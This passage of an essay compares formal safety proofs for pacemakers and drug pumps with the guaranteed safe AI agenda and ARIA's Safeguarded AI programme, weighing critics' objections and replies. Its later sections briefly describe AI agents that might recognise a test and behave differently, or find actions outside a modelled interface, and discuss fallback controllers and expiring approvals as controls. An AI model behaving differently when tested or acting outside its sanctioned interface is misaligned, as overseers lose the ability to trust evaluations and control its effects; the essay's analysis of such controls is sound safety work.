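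The pacing limits reach Level 5 because they restrict only when the device delivers a pulse. No specification about glucose can reach Level 5, because in some possible world glucose falls whatever the controller does.

One system can combine strict models of its own hardware with looser models of the people around it. Dalrymple and colleagues propose nondeterministic models of people, which allow a set of behaviours without giving their probabilities, so the verifier has to check them all. Kim and colleagues modelled nurses and patients this way by letting anyone press any pump button at any time.

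A second scale ranks verifiers from 0 to 10, and only Levels 8 to 10 provide strong guarantees. Level 9 verifiers give a sound bound on the probability of failure, and ordinary proofs belong to this level. Automated searches that use each result to choose the next test, like the falsification of insulin controllers, reach only Level 4 or 5.

The world model should also include its own uncertainty. In the simplest case, the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε in each step, and the verifier has proved the specification for n steps. The specification then holds in reality with a probability of at least:

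(1 − ε)ⁿ

If a glucose model has a 0.01% chance of being wrong in each five-minute step, a proof about one day (288 steps) holds with a probability of at least 97%. For a proof about 30 days, the figure drops to 42%.

The value of ε has to come from data on real patients, and a single value may not show how the errors are distributed across them. For example, a heart model without backward conduction is adequate for most patients but repeatedly wrong about the same few.

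### The Safeguarded AI programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a government funding body, has committed £59 million to a programme called Safeguarded AI, which Dalrymple first directed. ARIA (2024) originally sought a general method for producing AI agents and decision tools that manage physical systems with quantitative guarantees, and budgeted £5.4 million for a first phase of applications and £8.4 million for a second. Nine teams joined the first phase, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). One interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of the processes they described.

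ARIA also funded 22 theory projects to define languages for world models, specifications and proofs. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* listed 15 of them as active in 2026.

In November 2025 the agency cancelled a strand that would have trained specialised AI systems to use these languages. Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general AI models had improved faster than expected and would probably acquire the necessary skills anyway. Ammann reports in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, that £18 million moved to the shared tools as a result.

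ARIA later dropped the second phase of physical applications and turned to cybersecurity. It said it had hoped to demonstrate a safer way of offering high-risk AI than a general chat interface, but such AI had become openly available in the meantime. Eight projects now share £22 million to test whether AI can help prove that widely used software and hardware are secure.

ARIA did not give difficulty in modelling physical systems as a reason for the change, so the change does not show that the sceptics were right about world models. It does postpone a test of their view, because people wrote the rules of a computer program and can read them, unlike the rules of a body or a city. Ammann's thesis still lists medical-device controllers among the domains that might follow, but the programme ends in late 2027.

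### Support from the medical work

Dalrymple and colleagues cite medical devices as products that must meet exceptionally rigorous safety standards, and medical device software as an area where engineers routinely write safety specifications. Both descriptions make the field sound more rigorous than it has been. The FDA used to clear infusion pumps based on paperwork, without examining the devices, and Kim and colleagues could verify only 20 of the generic pump's 97 requirements on their model.

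Nora Ammann, who now directs Safeguarded AI, argues in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that a world model has to be accurate but need not be exact. For example, a model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees is useful if it does. The pacemaker and opioid interlock proofs support this argument because they used models of this kind. The random heart model used for the pacemaker has no realistic rhythm, and the interlock's timed model assumes that every patient's oxygen falls as fast as the fastest patient's, but both support conclusions about the devices.

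The medical work also includes working examples of a fallback. Ammann describes an arrangement called the black-box simplex architecture, which pairs an advanced controller that nobody has verified with a simple one that somebody has. At each step:

1. The advanced controller proposes an action.
2. A checker works out which states could follow over the next two steps.
3. If the simple controller could bring the system back to safety from all of them, the action goes ahead.
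4. Otherwise the simple controller takes over.

The verifier only has to show that the system stays recoverable, not that the advanced controller is safe. The anaesthesia layer from British Columbia follows a similar principle, with a safe infusion as the fallback. But when the layer had to suit all nine models at once, it gave most patients too little anaesthetic.

Finally, a guarantee can be probabilistic. Ammann rejects the claim, sometimes made by critics, that the only choices are certainty and a mere estimate. The medical literature supports her, because a regulator can use a stated limit on the failure rate even when that limit is not zero. But the limit applies only to the population the researchers sampled, and choosing that population was often the weakest step.

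### The sceptics and the replies

In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, a software developer who maintains a widely used testing library, accepts formal verification as one method among several but argues that its benefits are overstated. He says that with a world model "you haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around a bit," because somebody still has to show that the model matches reality. He would rather list specific threats and ask whether each one is real. The endless loop tachycardia case supports his view, because the checker's first answer was correct and only medical knowledge from outside the model revealed the hazard.

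Hatfield-Dodds's second objection is to a suggestion by some proponents that machines which make DNA should make only sequences proven harmless to people. He calls this a request for a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Another critic whom Ammann answers argues that predicting whether a virus is dangerous would require simulating a whole body at the molecular level.

The medical cases count against the strongest version of this objection. Researchers verified pacemakers without simulating the heart's molecules, and a model with three points and two paths was enough to reproduce a real hazard. But those models were used to answer narrow questions, such as whether a device can pace too fast, which concerns one number. The question of whether a given sequence could ever hurt anybody covers every way a body can go wrong.

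In reply, Ammann proposes a narrower check for viruses. A virus has to enter a cell, so a checker could compare each of its proteins with every protein on the surface of human cells and reject the sequence if any pair might allow entry. Because this check over-approximates the danger, it would also reject some useful gene therapies. It still depends on a reliable model of how proteins interact. It also assumes that entry through a known surface protein is the only route to harm, but a sequence that codes for a toxin, for instance, can be dangerous without any virus.

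Steve Omohundro, a co-author of the guaranteed safe AI paper, proposed a different approach in a comment on Ammann's essay. A biosafety board would approve a list of sequences, and the proof would show only that the machine cannot make anything else. This is much easier to verify than a claim about how sequences affect the body. Infusion pumps already work this way when they compare a dose with limits in a drug library. In both cases, the checks cannot catch a mistake in the list itself.

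Hatfield-Dodds replied under the same essay that useful over-approximations of the real world are not feasible, and that monitoring a system while it runs would be pointless if anyone truly had a guarantee. The second point is wrong for proofs about a patient model, which hold only while the patient behaves like the model. A monitor can check whether the patient still does. The alarm for infants having lung surgery detects a mismatch when its readings contradict both of its hypotheses.

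His complaint about the advocates' argument is harder to answer. He says they use well-understood, closed domains to show that the approach is feasible, but powerful general AI to show that it is important. Ammann concedes much of this in the essay, describing the approach as best suited to domains with solid science and no chaotic dynamics, such as power grids and supply chains. Ammann does not expect it to produce safe chatbots, or to work where the outcome depends on what one individual does. Insulin treatment is a borderline case, because the science is good but the outcome depends partly on what the patient chooses to eat.

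The designers of a self-driving car cannot list in advance everything it will encounter, such as every cyclist or fallen branch. For this problem, Dalrymple and colleagues draw on work by their co-author Sanjit Seshia and others, who recommend specifying safety for the whole vehicle, because engineers can define a collision but not a correct image of a pedestrian. Seshia's group also wants to connect proofs made during design with checks during operation. In their example, the car monitors whether its surroundings still match the model's assumptions. If they don't, a backup system with a shorter specification and weaker assumptions takes over. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists verifiable world models as a research direction but describes them as still challenging to construct.

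### Four features that made the medical proofs possible

| Feature | Pacemakers and drug pumps | A general AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow interface | Two or three electrodes, or one drug | Only if a designer imposes one |
| Known harm variable | Heart rate, blood oxygen, glucose | For some tasks |
| Safe state | Opioid pumps can stop; insulin, propofol and blood-pressure pumps often cannot | Often, until people depend on it |
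| Decades of measurement | Good for typical bodies, thin for unusual ones | No, but experiments are cheap to repeat |

The overnight insulin controller that Chen and colleagues verified chooses among five rates, or about 2.3 bits per decision. An agent that writes a page of code outputs thousands of bits, and the code may do things that nobody modelled. A designer can narrow the interface by letting only verified outputs through. Ammann suggests accepting an answer only with a proof that it is the single correct one, so that the agent can choose only between giving it and withholding it. Most useful work, such as writing a program or planning a treatment, has many acceptable answers. For such work, Ammann would limit how much choice the agent has, which gives weaker protection.

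Harm is easier to define for a patient's body than in general. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that "harm" has disputed borderline cases, and that a measurable substitute may stop tracking harm once a system optimises for it. Medicine has this problem even without an optimiser, as when extra oxygen after surgery keeps an oximeter's reading normal while the patient's breathing fails. Frequency and voltage are good harm variables for an agent that manages a power grid, but there are no good ones for an agent that answers any question from anybody.

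An agent that drafts reports resembles the opioid pump, because stopping it does little harm. An agent that runs a hospital's drug supply is closer to a pump for blood-pressure drugs, because stopping it can be dangerous. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest approving an AI system for a limited period, after which it shuts down or enters a safe mode unless it passes verification again. The interlock's expiring ticket works the same way, and it cannot undo a dose already given. Similarly, an approval period does not limit the effects of an email the agent has already sent or a program it has left running on another computer.

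AI agents are harder to measure than patients in one respect and easier in another. The glucose model rests on tracer studies of 204 people, and human bodies still work as they did then. AI models change within months, and Dalrymple and colleagues advise assuming that powerful AI will itself create situations without precedent. However, researchers can run an agent thousands of times from an identical starting point, which no clinic can do with a patient. As with virtual patients, enough runs without a failure put an upper limit on the failure rate. That limit applies only if the agent behaves in use as it did in the tests, and Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a system might recognise a test and behave differently.

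### People who respond and systems that search

People already adapt to medical devices in small ways, as when nurses check a patient less often because a machine is monitoring the patient. Dalrymple and colleagues give a similar example with self-driving cars, where a million safe miles are weaker evidence that the next million will be safe if other drivers become more aggressive around such cars.

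A worst-case bound still holds when someone deliberately looks for a weakness, provided that their behaviour lies within the set the verifier checked. A population-level guarantee assumes that cases arrive at random. If a system fails on 0.01% of random inputs, an attacker who finds one of those inputs can make it fail every time. Simulated patients drawn from a distribution are therefore a poor template for AI systems that face attackers. The random heart model, which may do anything at any moment, is a good one wherever the specification is simple enough.

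Neither kind covers an action outside the modelled interface. A pacemaker can affect the heart in a way that its model omits, for example when the ventricular lead picks up the pulse meant for the atrium. That fault occurs by accident in some patients, but an agent that plans may find such a route because it is useful for its task. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems through the physical behaviour of the hardware. They accept that proofs will have to include physics at some point, starting with simple verified sensors and chips.

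The record for verified software is still encouraging. Ammann cites seL4, a small operating-system core with a machine-checked proof. It withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a crewed helicopter, but its designers knew exactly which program the attackers could reach.

### When proofs become cheap

The labour of writing proofs has been a serious obstacle, but that is changing fast. According to *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, AI systems that train on feedback from a proof checker raised their success rate on miniF2F, a benchmark of formal mathematics problems, from 26% to 63% in one year. Ammann writes that ARIA is now funding tools for proofs that may be several orders of magnitude larger than any so far.

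People can trust such a proof without reading it if they trust the checker and understand the statement, which in pure mathematics may be only a few lines long. A statement such as "this controller keeps this patient's glucose above 70" is much longer in full, because it includes the equations for the patient, the range of each parameter, the largest meal and the worst sensor error. The checker does not verify any of these, so a mistake in one can leave the patient unprotected even though the proof is valid. Ammann argues more generally in the 2026 thesis that as proof becomes easier, trust concentrates in the specifications and assumptions, which people have to audit.

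Cheap proofs would remove some of the obstacles in the medical work:

| Obstacle | Would better automated proof help? |
|---|---|
| No proof for the Glycemic Safety Tube with insulin absorbed under the skin | Yes, if the controller is in fact safe in that model |
| Hand proofs that one heart model covers another | Yes |
| 23 pump requirements too vague or too dependent on the surroundings to formalise | Partly; AI can propose readings, but somebody has to choose |
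| The 10 seconds for a drug to act in the opioid interlock | No |
| Nine or ten patients standing for everyone who needs anaesthesia | No |

The last two need measurements. Ammann also expects AI to help with modelling by suggesting parts of a model, searching the scientific literature for hypotheses and producing surprising cases for an expert to judge. That could have helped the pacemaker researchers, since backward conduction was in the medical literature before they added it to their model. But it would not show which of two published propofol models fits a particular patient. Dalrymple and colleagues concede in a footnote that even perfect knowledge of physics would not be enough to determine whether a molecule is toxic to people, because that depends on facts about human cells that somebody has to observe.

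The environment model is likely to become the main bottleneck in verifying devices that act on the body, and it arguably already was in the insulin work. For software, the specification may be the harder part, because the environment consists largely of other programs that a verifier can analyze.

Some advocates in the medical field write as if neither bottleneck existed. In *The Future of Safety for SaMD* (software as a medical device), Malhotra, Sharma and colleagues (2026) recommend formal verification for artificial organs such as heart pumps and insulin systems. They write that testing covers chosen scenarios, while formal verification covers "those scenarios and every single other one, leaving nothing to chance". Several of them work for a start-up in the field or for Runtime Verification, which provides formal verification services, so they have a commercial interest in the claim.

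Taken literally, the claim is false, and Malhotra and colleagues correct it later in the same paper. They explain that a proof holds only for the written properties, under the recorded assumptions, and as far as the model matches the code. A quality specialist from the medical company Baxter adds that a proof is only as good as the requirements and model behind it. Malhotra and colleagues plan to introduce a patient model only when engineers test the whole system, and they claim safety at that stage "given stated assumptions". In listing past successes, they also report that formal analysis found five timing faults in the control software of NASA's Deep Space 1 probe before launch, but that faults of the same kind later interrupted its operations in flight.

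A more careful argument is that verification makes the remaining uncertainty explicit. Malhotra and colleagues recommend keeping a register of assumptions and monitoring the unproved ones while the device is in use. This is good practice, and it would have helped with the sensor errors in the insulin proofs, which the researchers had stated. It would not have helped with endless loop tachycardia, because the model had no path for signals to travel backwards and nobody had listed "signals never travel backwards" as an assumption. A monitor for the harm itself, such as a resting patient's heart staying at the pacemaker's upper limit for an hour, could have raised an alarm without anyone knowing the cause.
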